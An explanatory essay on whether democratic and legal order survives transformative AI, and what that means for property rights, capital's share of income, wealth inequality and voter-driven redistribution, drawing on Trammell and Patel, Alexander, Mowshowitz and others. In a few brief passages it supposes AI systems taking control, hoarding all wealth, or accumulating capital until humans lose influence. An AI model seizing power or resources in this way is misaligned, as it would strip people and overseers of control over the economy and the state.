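# Will the political order survive transformative AI, and what would that mean for property and redistribution?

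## What does it mean for the political order to persist or to break?

Transformative AI means AI that can do virtually all economically valuable work, with robots doing the physical part. If it arrives, most people will no longer be able to make a living by selling their labor. Since late 2024, economists, philosophers and bloggers have argued over what those people would live on instead, who would own the machines, and whether present-day ownership would still matter. Much of their disagreement comes from different forecasts about the political order, meaning the elections, courts, laws and enforcing powers that determine who rules and whose claims others must respect.

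Most income today comes from wages. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026), Ben Thompson puts the traditional division of income at about one third to capital and two thirds to labour. Capital includes factories, data centres and software, as well as the money that buys them. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put capital's historical share in rich countries at 20 to 40 percent, and they expect it to approach 100 percent once machines can replace workers everywhere.

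A person whose work no longer sells can live on assets, gifts or payments from the state. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, by Trammell and Patel's count, so they could not live on assets. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* (2026), puts charity at about 2 percent of US income and government redistribution at about 25 percent. He adds that in an economy a hundred times larger than today's, one percent of the total would equal everything people have now. Because the share needed is so small, the debate is less about scarcity than about the politics of whether anyone hands it over. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that workers would lose their present ability to refuse a stingy offer by withholding their labour. Politics and law alone would then set their income, and a government could halve the payments of people whose opinions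 it disliked.

Not everyone accepts the premise. Thompson expects people to keep paying for human work because a human did it, and Trammell and Patel themselves allow that wages could be high in absolute terms after full automation, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero. The rest of the argument matters less the more people can still earn from their work.

### The terms

A *property right* is a claim to use, sell or draw income from a thing, backed by some power that makes others respect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) gives the example of Jennifer, who owns a steel factory and wants to close it. If her employees occupy the plant to keep it running, she can call the police, who will evict them at public expense. Company shares depend on this public force even more than a factory does, because nobody can physically guard an entry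 in a register.

*Redistribution* is a transfer of income or assets under general rules, through taxes, benefits or public ownership, such as an income tax that pays for child benefit. *Expropriation* occurs when those in power take property without the owner's consent or full compensation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Redistribution* (2004), a local agency takes a condominium from the Jones family, pays them nothing and gives it to the Matua family.

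The line between redistribution and expropriation is blurry, and it will matter. Suppose an asset earns 5 percent a year and the state takes 10 percent of its value each year. The holding would halve in about twelve years, and the owner might fairly call that gradual confiscation. If the asset instead doubled every year, as it might in a very fast-growing automated economy, the same tax would leave the owner 80 percent richer each year. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act is a borderline case. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, which criticizes the bill, describes it as making AI developers transfer up to half their corporate value to a federal fund that pays dividends to the public. It would be a general rule enacted by a legislature, which makes it redistribution. But it would also take shares from their owners,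 and Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, which discusses the politics of the idea, calls it "expropriation".

*Continuity* means that today's democratic and legal order survives the arrival of transformative AI and changes only by its own rules. Drastic reform is still possible. *Liberalism Forever* (2026), by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, cites the break-up of Standard Oil, one of the most powerful companies in the world, which happened without anyone overthrowing a government.

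A *break* occurs when someone replaces that order without following its rules, through a coup, a revolution or another seizure of power, or when AI systems take control. *On Owning Galaxies*, a January 2026 essay, compares such a break to the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, who had much gold but a weaker army.

Continuity in this sense is open only to some people, because those who have no real vote now would also have no vote over the proceeds of AI if the political order persisted. L Rudolf L (2024), in *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a concept close to transformative AI), counts about 13 percent of the world's population as living in liberal democracies and 27 percent in closed autocracies.

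### The fork

L Rudolf L argued that whoever holds significant capital when AI replaces labour will keep a permanent advantage. Alexander gave eight reasons to doubt this in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025). Two of them present the alternatives discussed in this section, that the political order persists or that it breaks.

One possibility is that governments stay strong enough for normal democratic rules to apply, which Alexander called "pretty likely". He describes several ways this could happen. Governments could require AI systems to obey the state over the companies that built them. A government might control so many AI systems of its own that nobody could overthrow it. Or power might be spread across so many companies and smaller institutions that no plotter could assemble a majority of it, which is also what stops coups now. Voters who reject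 wealth taxes today, while the economy still needs capitalists, might feel differently about taxing "immortal unemployed plutocrats". Alexander expects that taxes high enough to push the return on wealth, *r*, below the growth rate of the economy, *g*, would eventually produce equality, because the gap compounds. A fortune that grows at 3 percent after tax in an economy that grows at 5 percent loses half its relative size in about 36 years, even if its owner spends nothing, and the share it loses goes to whoever receives the tax.

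The other reason is that AI overturns the existing order so thoroughly that property relations lose all meaning. In Alexander's gentle version of this, superintelligent systems rule like benevolent gods and level out wealth, either at once or over a generation or two so that the rich do not feel robbed. He was not optimistic that this would happen, because AI companies would have to tell each system to follow its own moral judgement over instructions, and neither companies nor governments have much interest in that.

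Alexander did not present these as the only two possibilities. His list begins with the case in which AI kills everyone, which makes the subject moot. A year later, a reader of Astral Codex Ten turned the idea into a strict either/or. If the present order persists, citizens can vote themselves an income; if it does not, "why would you expect your property rights to be respected?" The reader was addressing people in Silicon Valley who were hurrying to get rich before AI ended their chance to do so, and the argument has force as an answer to them. But it changes the second possibility: Alexander had everybody sharing in the result when the old order falls, while the reader said only that owners would lose their protection, not who would gain.

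Zvi Mowshowitz gives a more careful version in *Dos Capital* (2026). If meaningful democratic control persists while inequality grows extreme, he expects massive redistribution, including the confiscation of the largest fortunes. If democratic control does not persist, the outcome depends on whoever has taken control, and he leaves open what they would do.

### Security and sharing

The either/or combines the question of whether property is secure with the question of whether wealth is shared. These are already separate in law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a private property system commits society to enforcing owners' rights, whether many people hold them or very few. Any concern about rich and poor has to be addressed separately, through tax and welfare policy. The two questions give four possible outcomes, and either path can lead to any of them.

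| Outcome | How continuity could lead there | How a break could lead there |
|---|---|---|
| **Kept and taxed** | Voters tax capital and the state pays out the revenue | A ruling committee keeps money and markets and funds a basic income |
| **Kept and untaxed** | Tax bills fail, or capital moves out of reach | A junta protects the fortunes of the owners who backed it |
| **Seized and shared** | A legislature takes over an AI monopoly and distributes the proceeds | Revolutionaries or benevolent AI systems level wealth |
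| **Seized and hoarded** | An elected government takes over AI firms and spends the returns on its own supporters | A coup leader, or a set of AI systems, keeps everything |

L Rudolf L's essay describes both of the "kept" outcomes, neither of which requires a coup. In the best case, the world resembles "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil as the source of wealth that lets everyone live well. In a worse case, AI trillionaires hold nearly unchecked power, and what people owned at the transition permanently determines their class. Existing property titles remain valid in both cases, but the cases differ in whether anyone can tax and restrain the owners.

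Shareholders could lose their property even if the political order persists. Goldstein and Salib argue that if a single private company owned all the AI labour, it would be politically easy for a democracy to expropriate the company and spread the gains. Growth would slow, but most voters would be better off, and the arrangement could last as long as a small minority of voters produced most of the output. Trammell and Patel mention a more complete version, in which the state owns all capital, AI entrepreneurs compete to use it, and citizens receive cash. They raise it as the logical alternative for anyone who does not care about keeping economic power widely spread.

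A break in the political order need not wipe out fortunes. In the comments under *On Owning Galaxies*, Alexander argued that the head of an AI company could hardly seize power alone. He would need allies in government and business, some of them perhaps large shareholders, and such a group might keep money for the same reasons the present system does. Mowshowitz guesses that most small groups in control would redistribute something while letting the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, rise close to 1. These are guesses about hypothetical rulers, but they show that concluding property is void because the order breaks also requires an assumption about who breaks it.

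The hardest cell to fill is the one where a democracy seizes wealth and hoards it. A leader who must win elections has to please a large share of the public, which encourages spreading the money around. But a leader can win a majority without sharing with everyone, and state ownership does not by itself give the public control. Schneier on Security similarly criticizes national AI projects that call for public money without guaranteeing public control.

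Which distinction matters to someone depends on what they own. Someone with no assets gets nothing whether owners keep their fortunes untaxed or others seize and hoard them, and so has little reason to care which happens. A shareholder cares a great deal, because a seizure could take their shares.

### When the forms survive and the influence does not

Gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence over the economy and the state by small steps, fits neither path well. Elections take place, courts sit, the registers list the same owners as before, and nobody has staged a coup, yet what citizens want has less and less effect on what the state does. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, lists this as a separate worry from coups by AI company executives and rule by a tiny oligarchy.

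This case counts as continuity under the definitions above, since nobody broke a rule. But what people hope to get from continuity depends on voters being able to pass a tax and the state being able to collect it. Mowshowitz accounts for this by putting "meaningful" before "democratic" and by asking for taxes that "end up actually getting paid". A workable test is whether a majority that wanted a new tax on capital could get it enacted, collected and paid out. If it could not, the surviving constitution offers people without assets little more than a break would.

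Property can lose its substance in the same way. In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit predicted that AI systems would end up with the capital because they would understand new kinds of assets sooner than human investors could. Every property title might stay valid while the human share of wealth fell towards zero. Goldstein and Salib doubt that democracies would let this go so far. The case is awkward for both sides because it would not happen on a particular day, as a coup does, and people might not know that it had happened.

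### A short chronology

- **28 December 2024:** L Rudolf L published the essay that opened the exchange.
- **Early January 2025:** Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten.
- **April 2025:** Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, expanded L Rudolf L's essay into a series.
- **29 December 2025:** Trammell and Patel published *Capital in the 22nd Century*.
- **January 2026:** Replies came from Thompson, from Mowshowitz, from *On Owning Galaxies*, from Brian Albrecht in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) and from Alexander in Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*.
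- **August 2026:** Goldstein and Salib published *Liberalism Forever*.

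## How unequal would wealth become if property held and little were redistributed?

Trammell and Patel argue that wealth would concentrate without limit if the political order survived, courts kept protecting every property title, and voters mostly left capital alone. They borrow their model from the French economist Thomas Piketty, whose 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* argued that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. It grows, in his account, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a fully automated future, because full automation changes how machines and workers affect each other's value.

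### Why piling up capital used to raise wages

In a workshop with ten workers and five hammers, five more hammers double the output. An eleventh adds almost nothing because nobody is free to use it. Hammer owners now compete for workers, so they can charge very little rent and the workers' pay rises. Economists call capital and labour *gross complements* when, as one becomes plentiful, its price falls faster than its quantity grows, so its share of total income shrinks. Trammell and Patel give the example of a small group who own all the oases in a desert. If they keep digging new ones until the desert is a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less from it in total, and everyone who drinks it benefits.

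In the past, two effects kept inequality from capital accumulation in check. When the rich invested more, they lowered the return on what other owners already had and raised the wages of people who owned nothing. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the US economy. Among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker also tend to pay a smaller share of income to capital. The evidence is slightly mixed, though, since capital's share of income in US business outside farming has recently risen as high as 44 percent.

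If the owners replace the hammers with robots that do the hammering themselves, the eleventh robot adds as much as the first, so they can keep adding robots without lowering their returns. Capital and labour are then *gross substitutes*, and capital's share of income rises as capital accumulates. If a hundred workers and a thousand robots each do the same work and earn the same amount, the robots' owners collect about 91 percent of the income. With a million robots they collect 99.99 percent, even if no worker has taken a pay cut. Trammell and Patel expect the capital share to tend to 1 in this sense.

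A high capital share makes incomes unequal only if few people own the capital. Concentrated ownership also matters only if the thing owned brings in a lot of income. Two private firms produce 60 to 80 percent of America's carrots, but this hardly affects inequality because carrots bring in so little of the national income. Full automation would make nearly all income go to capital, which is already the most unequally owned source of income.

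### What Americans own now

Trammell and Patel give these Gini coefficients:

| What the coefficient measures | Gini |
|---|---|
| US income before redistribution | 0.42 |
| Income in South Africa in 2014, the highest on record for any country | 0.63 |
| US wealth | 0.75 |
| US ownership of public company shares | above 0.9 |
| Income after full automation (illustrative) | 0.95 |

If all Americans held their wealth in the same index fund, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75 as capital's share of income approached 1. But Americans hold different assets, and automation seems least likely to raise the value of those that poorer households own.

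Real estate, usually a home, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. A cheap house doesn't help build or run computers and robots. The very rich of the future may bid up the price of the most beautiful beaches, but Trammell and Patel don't expect them to want the million or so single-family homes around Kansas City. Most of what a home buyer pays for is the building or the closeness to other people, not the land itself. The price of the median US house, $411,000, would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Buildings and closeness to other people would both matter less in an automated economy. A paid-off house would still save its owner the rent, but its value would not keep up with wealth invested in robots.

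Pensions invested in shares would do better, for those who have them. In 2022, 42 percent of Americans held no stock. The wealthiest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded shares held by American households, and the bottom half own 1 percent.

Even a good pension plan may miss the fastest growth, because much of it happens in private firms. When Trammell and Patel were writing, an American with an ordinary retirement account could not use it to buy a direct stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, but the sultan of Oman could buy one. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent. The usual explanation is that more of a firm's value now lies in technology that is hard for outsiders to assess and would lose value if the firm made it public. Only large investors can afford to investigate it. Extreme inequality would shut small investors out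 further, since few companies would bear the cost of a public listing "to get access to everyone else's nickels".

Trammell sounded less worried about this in June 2026, when Patel interviewed him and Alex Imas, who directs AGI economics at Google DeepMind. Trammell said that OpenAI and Anthropic looked likely to go public before long, and he guessed that ordinary people would find it easier over time to invest in the whole economy. That would weaken the argument about private firms, but it would not help people who have nothing to invest.

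The same reasoning applies between countries. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines made their underused workers much more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that once robots do the work, each country's income per person will stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil and minerals would not close the gap soon, since natural resources earn only around 5 percent of world income and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

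### Divergence

The figure of 0.95 applies to a world in which inequality has stopped growing. To derive it, Trammell and Patel assume that everyone faces the same tax rate, suffers no sudden losses, saves the same fraction of income and earns the same return. They expect the assumptions about saving and returns to be false.

Suppose two people each have $1 million that earns 20 percent a year. If one saves 90 percent of the income and the other saves 50 percent, their fortunes grow at 18 and 10 percent a year. After 50 years the first has about $3.9 billion and the second about $117 million, a ratio of 33 to 1. The second person is still rich, and spends more than the first for about 23 years. After that, 10 percent of the first person's much larger income exceeds 50 percent of the second's.

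Unequal returns have a similar effect. If both owners save 90 percent, but one earns 20 percent and the other earns 15 percent because they are shut out of the best private deals, the ratio of their wealth after 50 years is about 7 to 1.

People have always differed in how much they save, but several things used to limit how unequal this made them. Extra capital pushed down returns and pushed up wages. New founders took markets from old firms. Heirs wasted fortunes, while poorer people earned and saved. Under full automation, wasteful heirs would be the only one of these limits left, and Trammell and Patel expect owners to set up trusts that stop descendants from spending quickly. A family that squandered its capital could never earn it back. Dividing fortunes among children could also limit inequality, but Alexander doubts in Astral Codex Ten that it would do much, because some rich people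 will split their fortunes thousands of ways and others will not split them at all.

### A frozen order

L Rudolf L claims that those who own capital at the transition keep a permanent advantage. This differs from the claim that wealth gaps will keep growing, though people often conflate the two. He is mainly concerned with how outsiders rise. Able people without capital can now beat rich incumbents because talent is hard to buy. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before SpaceX was founded and funded it better for most of its history, yet SpaceX far surpassed it. Once anyone with enough money can run copies of the best AI engineer or entrepreneur, outsiders can no longer rise this way.

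Alexander restates the argument in terms of investment. Everyone would have about equally good AI advisers and so earn about the same return. Inequality might rise one last time as the owners of AI shares pulled ahead, but afterwards all fortunes would grow at the same rate and each person's share of total wealth would stay fixed. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca 2025) formally models a similar cutoff, with households receiving AI labour according to their wealth at the moment transformative AI arrives. In the baseline, a household with twice the wealth gets twice the AI labour, and in a more unequal variant it gets four times as much.

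The Gini coefficient stays the same if the distribution of wealth is frozen, but moves towards 1 if fortunes diverge. Divergence can also let some people overtake others who started out richer. In the example above, a patient investor who began with a thousandth of the spender's fortune would overtake the spender after about 98 years, provided both could buy the same investments. Alexander imagines a faster case, in which returns are a thousandfold a year and everyone receives a basic income of $50,000. A person who invested half of it would have $25 million a year later, while a neighbour who spent it all would have nothing saved.

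As long as people save at different rates, the forecast that their wealth will diverge seems better founded than the forecast that relative wealth will freeze, because a complete freeze would require everyone to behave alike. L Rudolf L's point about work holds in either case. People with no assets and no income beyond their daily needs could not accumulate wealth.

### Would labour's share really vanish?

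The economist Brian Albrecht accepts, in Economic Forces, that AI could make capital a good substitute for labour and that capital's share would then rise. But he argues that it need not reach 100 percent. Labour's share falls to zero only if machines replace people perfectly in every task, or if capital outgrows labour forever. For capital to keep outgrowing labour, the next machine must always earn more than its loss in value plus the minimum return that savers demand. Fast progress makes this harder, because each new generation of chips makes the last one obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value a year and savers demand 3 percent, the next machine must earn more than 33 percent, however many machines already exist. Otherwise accumulation stops, perhaps with capital's share at 70 or 80 percent.

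Thirty-three percent is high by today's standards, but a robot that can build a copy of itself within a year could exceed it. The objection is stronger on "forever", since land or energy must run short eventually. But that would not necessarily help workers. Trammell and Patel expect almost all income to go to natural resources in the very long run, in which case it would go to whoever owned the land.

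Albrecht's intermediate case would also be extremely unequal. If 70 percent of income went to capital, and Americans divided it as they now divide publicly traded stock, the richest 1 percent would get about 38 percent of national income from capital alone. The bottom half would get 0.7 percent, plus their wages. Whether capital also takes the last 20 or 30 percent of income therefore matters a great deal to workers, but it has less effect on the forecast that the richest would pull further ahead of everyone else.

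Albrecht also objects to Trammell and Patel's remedy, a global, progressive tax on capital. He argues that workers would end up paying much of it. Suppose savers insist on 4 percent after tax and the state takes a third of their return. They will stop adding capital until it earns 6 percent before tax. Firms then use fewer machines per worker, which lowers output and wages. The loss is worse if firms can easily substitute workers for machines, because they then shed more machines when machines cost more. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still consume it instead of investing it.

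This argument is about the decades in which people still earn wages. Mowshowitz objects in *Dos Capital* that it does not address a world in which capital has already replaced labour. Albrecht could reply that everyone has to live through the transition first. Trammell and Patel concede that taxing capital would slow growth more after full automation than it does today, but they would accept the slower growth to limit inequality.

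### Would people keep paying for people?

Thompson objects in Stratechery that people will keep wanting human work, which he expects to support a whole economy of courtship, art and entertainment. He also accuses Trammell and Patel of inconsistency, because if envy survives abundance, the desire for human company should too. His argument from history is weaker on its own. In 1810, 81 percent of Americans worked in agriculture. Two hundred years later 1 percent did, and the rest had moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. But those jobs needed abilities that machines lacked and that transformative AI would by definition have.

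Trammell (2026), in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, shows how this could make his own forecast wrong. Suppose a person's satisfaction is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machines can supply up to ten units of satisfaction and people only one, so this consumer does not especially favor human work. L stays at 1, because the number of people is limited, while K grows. If prices follow the value of the next unit, human services take about 9 percent of spending when K is 1, 52 percent when K is 5 and 99 percent when K is 10. The share of spending on human services rises because machine goods become so abundant that their price collapses.

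Trammell still thinks labour's share will probably fall towards zero. Other things will stay scarce as well, such as natural beaches and patented goods. Success in contests like war and litigation depends on having more than the other side, so spending on machines need not level off. Human services also take up the customer's time. Many people prefer a driverless taxi and would not switch to one with a driver even if it were free, and a play must compete with whatever entertainment machines can offer that evening. The sector also starts small, with wages in arts, entertainment and recreation coming to less than 0.6 percent of US output.

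Imas thinks performers are the wrong comparison. In the interview with Patel, he described a doctor who still delivers the diagnosis in person after AI has taken over the paperwork. If patients pay extra for that, the whole job belongs to what he calls the relational sector. He also reported an experiment in which people offered much more for a unique art print when a person had made it than when AI had. When they learned that there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its premium, but the price of the AI print didn't change. This is evidence that people prefer human work and that the preference weakens when the product feels less personal. Nobody yet has the data to estimate how many jobs this preference could support.

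Trammell agreed in the same conversation that automation's effect on the overall capital share is ambiguous. His central guess rests on people continuing to invent new things to buy, as they have in the past. A Mongolian economist of the distant past might have missed this and predicted that people would soon have enough horses and yogurt and would spend the rest of their money on singers. He and Patel added that anyone who never tires of accumulating capital will save more, end up with most of the wealth, and so determine what the economy produces. Imas answered that rich industrialists have usually wanted admiration, and built libraries to win it.

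Even if Thompson is right about labour's share, most people might not benefit, because Trammell notes that a few star entertainers could collect nearly all of it. Thompson also argues that people whose every material desire is met have little reason to care who owns the robots. But somebody has to give the goods to people who cannot pay. Mowshowitz pointed out in *Dos Capital*, replying to the investor Garry Tan's defence of open markets against redistribution, that people without capital can still starve when prices fall. If that problem were solved, he would be happy with a thousand times his present wealth while others owned galaxies, as long as they could not use their wealth to gain power over him.

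### Property claims without limit

Mowshowitz grants that the conclusion follows from the stated premises, an inference he calls "basic math". He objects to Trammell and Patel's unstated assumptions that humanity will survive and flourish, and that people will remain the main owners of capital and keep investing sensibly among machines smarter than they are. He objects above all to the assumption that everyone will respect private property indefinitely and at any scale, even that of galaxies. He finds this especially strange in an essay that calls for heavy taxes on wealth, which he considers the "nice" way of not respecting property. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compared such claims to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card and waving it at the sea. Thompson also doubts that such capable AI would stay within the property law of 2025.

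Trammell and Patel's argument is conditional on Piketty's model of inequality holding in a world of capital-driven growth, and on AI eventually creating such a world. Mowshowitz's objection therefore doesn't refute their reasoning, but it makes the outcome less likely, which should matter to anyone who treats the essay as a forecast.

Inequality may also undermine the assumption that property holds. A reader of *Dos Capital* argued that Mowshowitz had treated the two as separate, when extreme inequality destroys the social compact that makes property enforceable. People with no stake in an order stop defending it, on this view, so inequality could not grow without limit, because at some point property rights would no longer be enforced. But Trammell and Patel mention that a state or ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolt without popular support, which could keep property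 secure.

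## Would voters in a surviving democracy choose to redistribute?

The forecast of ever-rising inequality assumes that voters would not tax capital heavily. The best-known economic model of voting on taxes predicts that they would. Meltzer and Richard presented it in *A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (1981) to explain why taxes and benefits had grown for decades in most countries with elected governments. Their explanation is based on the gap between average income and the median voter's income.

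### The voter in the middle

Suppose five people earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $60,000 and $350,000. The median income is $40,000, but the one high earner pulls the average up to $100,000. A flat tax of 30 percent, paid back in equal shares, gives everyone $30,000. The median earner pays $12,000 in tax and so gains $18,000 overall. The person earning $60,000 gains $12,000, and only the richest loses. Four of the five would vote for the tax. In actual income distributions, the average is also above the median.

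The median voter decides the tax rate because poorer people prefer higher rates. The median voter and everyone richer will vote against any rate above the median voter's favourite, and the median voter and everyone poorer will vote against any rate below it.

So far nothing stops the median voter from demanding a tax of 100 percent. Meltzer and Richard trace this simple version of the idea to Alexis de Tocqueville and remark that it "explains too much". Their own model adds that taxes discourage work, and that voters know it. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2013), in *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality*, give a compact formula for a voter's income after tax and transfer:

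(1 − τ)y + τȳ − C(τ)ȳ

Here τ is the tax rate, y is the voter's own income, ȳ is the average, and C(τ) is the share of total income that the tax wastes. The voter wants to raise the rate until C′(τ), the waste caused by the last small increase, equals 1 − y/ȳ. Suppose the waste is the square of the rate, so that a 30 percent tax destroys 9 percent of income. The median earner in the example then prefers a 30 percent tax and ends up with $49,000. Someone on the average income wants no tax, and someone with no income wants 50 percent, the rate that maximizes the payment. In Meltzer and Richard's fuller model, a decisive voter who does not work also picks the rate that maximizes the payment.

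Full automation would put most voters close to that position. Trammell and Patel's illustrative income Gini of 0.95 leaves very little for the middle. For any given Gini, median income is highest relative to the average when the bottom half has nothing, one person is enormously rich and everyone else has the median income. In that case, the Gini is 1 minus a quarter of the ratio of median to average income. So at a Gini of 0.95, the median voter has at most a fifth of the average income and, with the same waste as before, wants a tax of at least 40 percent.

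Acemoglu and colleagues point out that more inequality does not always bring more redistribution. In a society with incomes of 2, 3 and 7, the median voter is below the average of 4 and wants a tax. In a society with incomes of 0, 4 and 8, inequality is greater, but the median voter has the average income and wants no tax. By the formula above, this exception cannot occur once the Gini exceeds 0.75, because the median income must then be below the average.

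Full automation would also remove the only limit on redistribution in Meltzer and Richard's model, which is that taxes discourage people from working. But the model contains no capital or saving, and a tax on the owners of robots leaves them less to reinvest. Suppose capital earns 20 percent a year, the owners reinvest everything they keep after tax, and everyone else spends what they receive. A 50 percent tax on capital income at first pays out twice as much as a 25 percent tax, but capital grows by 10 percent a year instead of 15. After about 16 years, the lower tax pays out more each year. Even voters who own nothing might prefer a moderate rate if they are patient and trust that the payments will continue.

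Meltzer and Richard also noticed that people who don't work can disagree about what to tax. A pensioner with a large property income has reason to support taxes on wages and oppose taxes on property. After wages disappear, a retired couple with an index fund and a former truck driver with no savings might vote differently on property taxes, because only the couple has income from property.

### What a leader needs

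Goldstein and Salib reach a similar prediction by looking at politicians. They use selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power and focuses on the size of the winning coalition, the group of people they must please to do so.

If a country of 1,000 people has a government with $1 million to spend, a ruler who needs the support of ten can give each of them $100,000, and no public service could be worth as much to them. A leader who needs 501 can give each only about $2,000. If the same money buys a clinic worth $3,000 to every resident, the clinic wins more support than the cash would. Leaders of democracies provide public goods because that is the cheapest way to keep their jobs, whatever they think of the poor. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why AI would change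 this. They also expect broad demand for transfers, since most voters, not only a disadvantaged minority, would have lost their work.

The theory predicts clinics better than it predicts a universal income. Everyone can use a clinic, but a government can send cash to just 501 of 1,000 voters. A leader needs a further reason to pay the other 499, such as not knowing who will vote for whom. The argument also depends on leaders continuing to need a majority, which the loss of work might make less certain.

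### How owners could keep control

Both arguments assume that the vote settles policy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*, distinguish *de jure* power, which comes from political institutions, from *de facto* power, which people can acquire by other means. When a country extends the vote, the old elite loses de jure power but has a reason to invest more in de facto power, which can cancel some or all of the change. Acemoglu and Robinson call one possible outcome captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic institutions still favour the elite. Acemoglu and colleagues list lobbying, influence over parties, control of the local police and the use of armed groups among the ways an elite can capture a democracy.

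A 5 percent wealth tax on a $100 billion fortune would take $5 billion, so it is worthwhile for the owner to spend $100 million against the tax if that lowers its chance of passing by more than two percentage points. An ordinary voter who might gain $1,000 from the tax has no comparable reason to fund a campaign. Full automation would give the owners more to protect and more to spend. But voters' whole livelihood might then depend on the result, which would presumably make them harder to sway with advertising.

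The timing of redistribution would also matter. Goldstein and Salib note that tax policy partly determines who owns AI. The earlier a country spreads ownership, the less money its richest citizens have to buy influence later.

Elites can also protect themselves in advance by writing the rules. In *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy*, a 2018 book with data going back to 1800, Albertus and Menaldo argue that outgoing authoritarian regimes often design the democracies that replace them, using electoral systems, appointed legislators, legal immunities, friendly constitutional courts and supermajority requirements. In South Africa, the party of apartheid secured a place in the first democratic government, under a deal that also gave whites in some provinces a local veto over policies that affected them. Two decades later, inequality was higher than at the end of apartheid, and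 black citizens earned on average a sixth of what white citizens earned.

One country's experience is not enough to show that the constitutional deal caused this, and Albertus and Menaldo also blame a new black elite that guards its own wealth. The parallel with AI is also loose, because the United States is not emerging from a dictatorship, but a group that expects to lose control and can still influence the rules would have the same motive. Constitutional protections like these don't always last. Albertus and Menaldo study Sweden and Chile to explain why some democracies manage to replace such constitutions.

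### What democracies have done so far

The largest study of the question gives some support to each side. Acemoglu and colleagues classified 184 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960 to 2010 and tracked what happened when a country's status changed. In the long run, democracy raised tax revenue as a share of GDP by about 16 percent, which would take a country from 20 percent of GDP to about 23. They found no robust effect on inequality.

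They acknowledge that poor data on inequality may explain part of this. But they also found that inequality tended to rise after democratization where a few people owned most of the land, which they interpret as a sign of capture. Where the middle class was relatively rich, both taxes and inequality tended to rise. That fits Director's law, an old suggestion that the middle class uses democracy to take from both the rich and the poor. They present these results as correlations, not as estimates of democracy's effects.

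Their data concern countries that became democracies. Comparisons between existing democracies with more and less inequality are more relevant to AI, and the median-voter model has done badly in those. In *Does the Median Voter Model Explain the Size of Government?* (1998), Gouveia and Masia tested the model on US states from 1979 to 1991. The model predicts that states where inequality grew would devote more of their income to redistribution, but they found little evidence of this. Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro say in *Inequality and the Size of Government* (2017) that empirical work often rejects the prediction.

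These results should lower confidence that inequality automatically produces redistribution. They are weaker evidence about extreme cases, because in every state in that sample most working-age adults could earn a wage, and the differences in inequality were tiny compared with a move from today's income Gini to 0.95. A voter with a job may reasonably worry that he will lose it if the government taxes employers.

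### The California votes of 2026

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. Other residents would have owed nothing. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), 52 percent voted no, in an election that went well for Democrats and progressives across the country. Voters also approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, with 51.3 percent of the vote, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Tax the Rich -- Sometimes* (2026).

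A simple reading of the median-voter model predicts a landslide for the tax. Money is the obvious explanation for its defeat. Opponents outspent supporters by 10 to 1, and a committee that fought Proposition 40 and backed Proposition 42 raised more than $333 million, nearly a third of it from Google co-founder Sergey Brin. Support for the tax fell by six points in the last two months of the campaign, which turned a narrow lead into a defeat. Billionaires also gave most of the money for Proposition 42, $159 million according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). Unions of firefighters and police officers promoted the measure as protection for pensions and retirement accounts, though supporters of the billionaire tax said they had never targeted ordinary retirement accounts. The campaign fits Acemoglu and Robinson's model well, in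 that a small group with a great deal at stake spent heavily, within the rules, and got the policy it wanted.

But a well-informed voter could also have opposed the tax out of self-interest. California relies heavily on income tax from its richest residents, and Brin and his co-founder Larry Page had already started cutting ties with the state. The tax would have raised money once, while each departure would reduce revenue every year. Governor Gavin Newsom, Planned Parenthood and the state's largest teachers' union all opposed the measure. Thad Kousser, a political scientist quoted by Lost Coast Outpost, called it "an unforced error" to give healthcare almost all the proceeds when other services would share the losses if billionaires left. Because campaign money paid to spread the argument against the tax, we can't tell from the result whether the spending or the argument itself persuaded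 voters.

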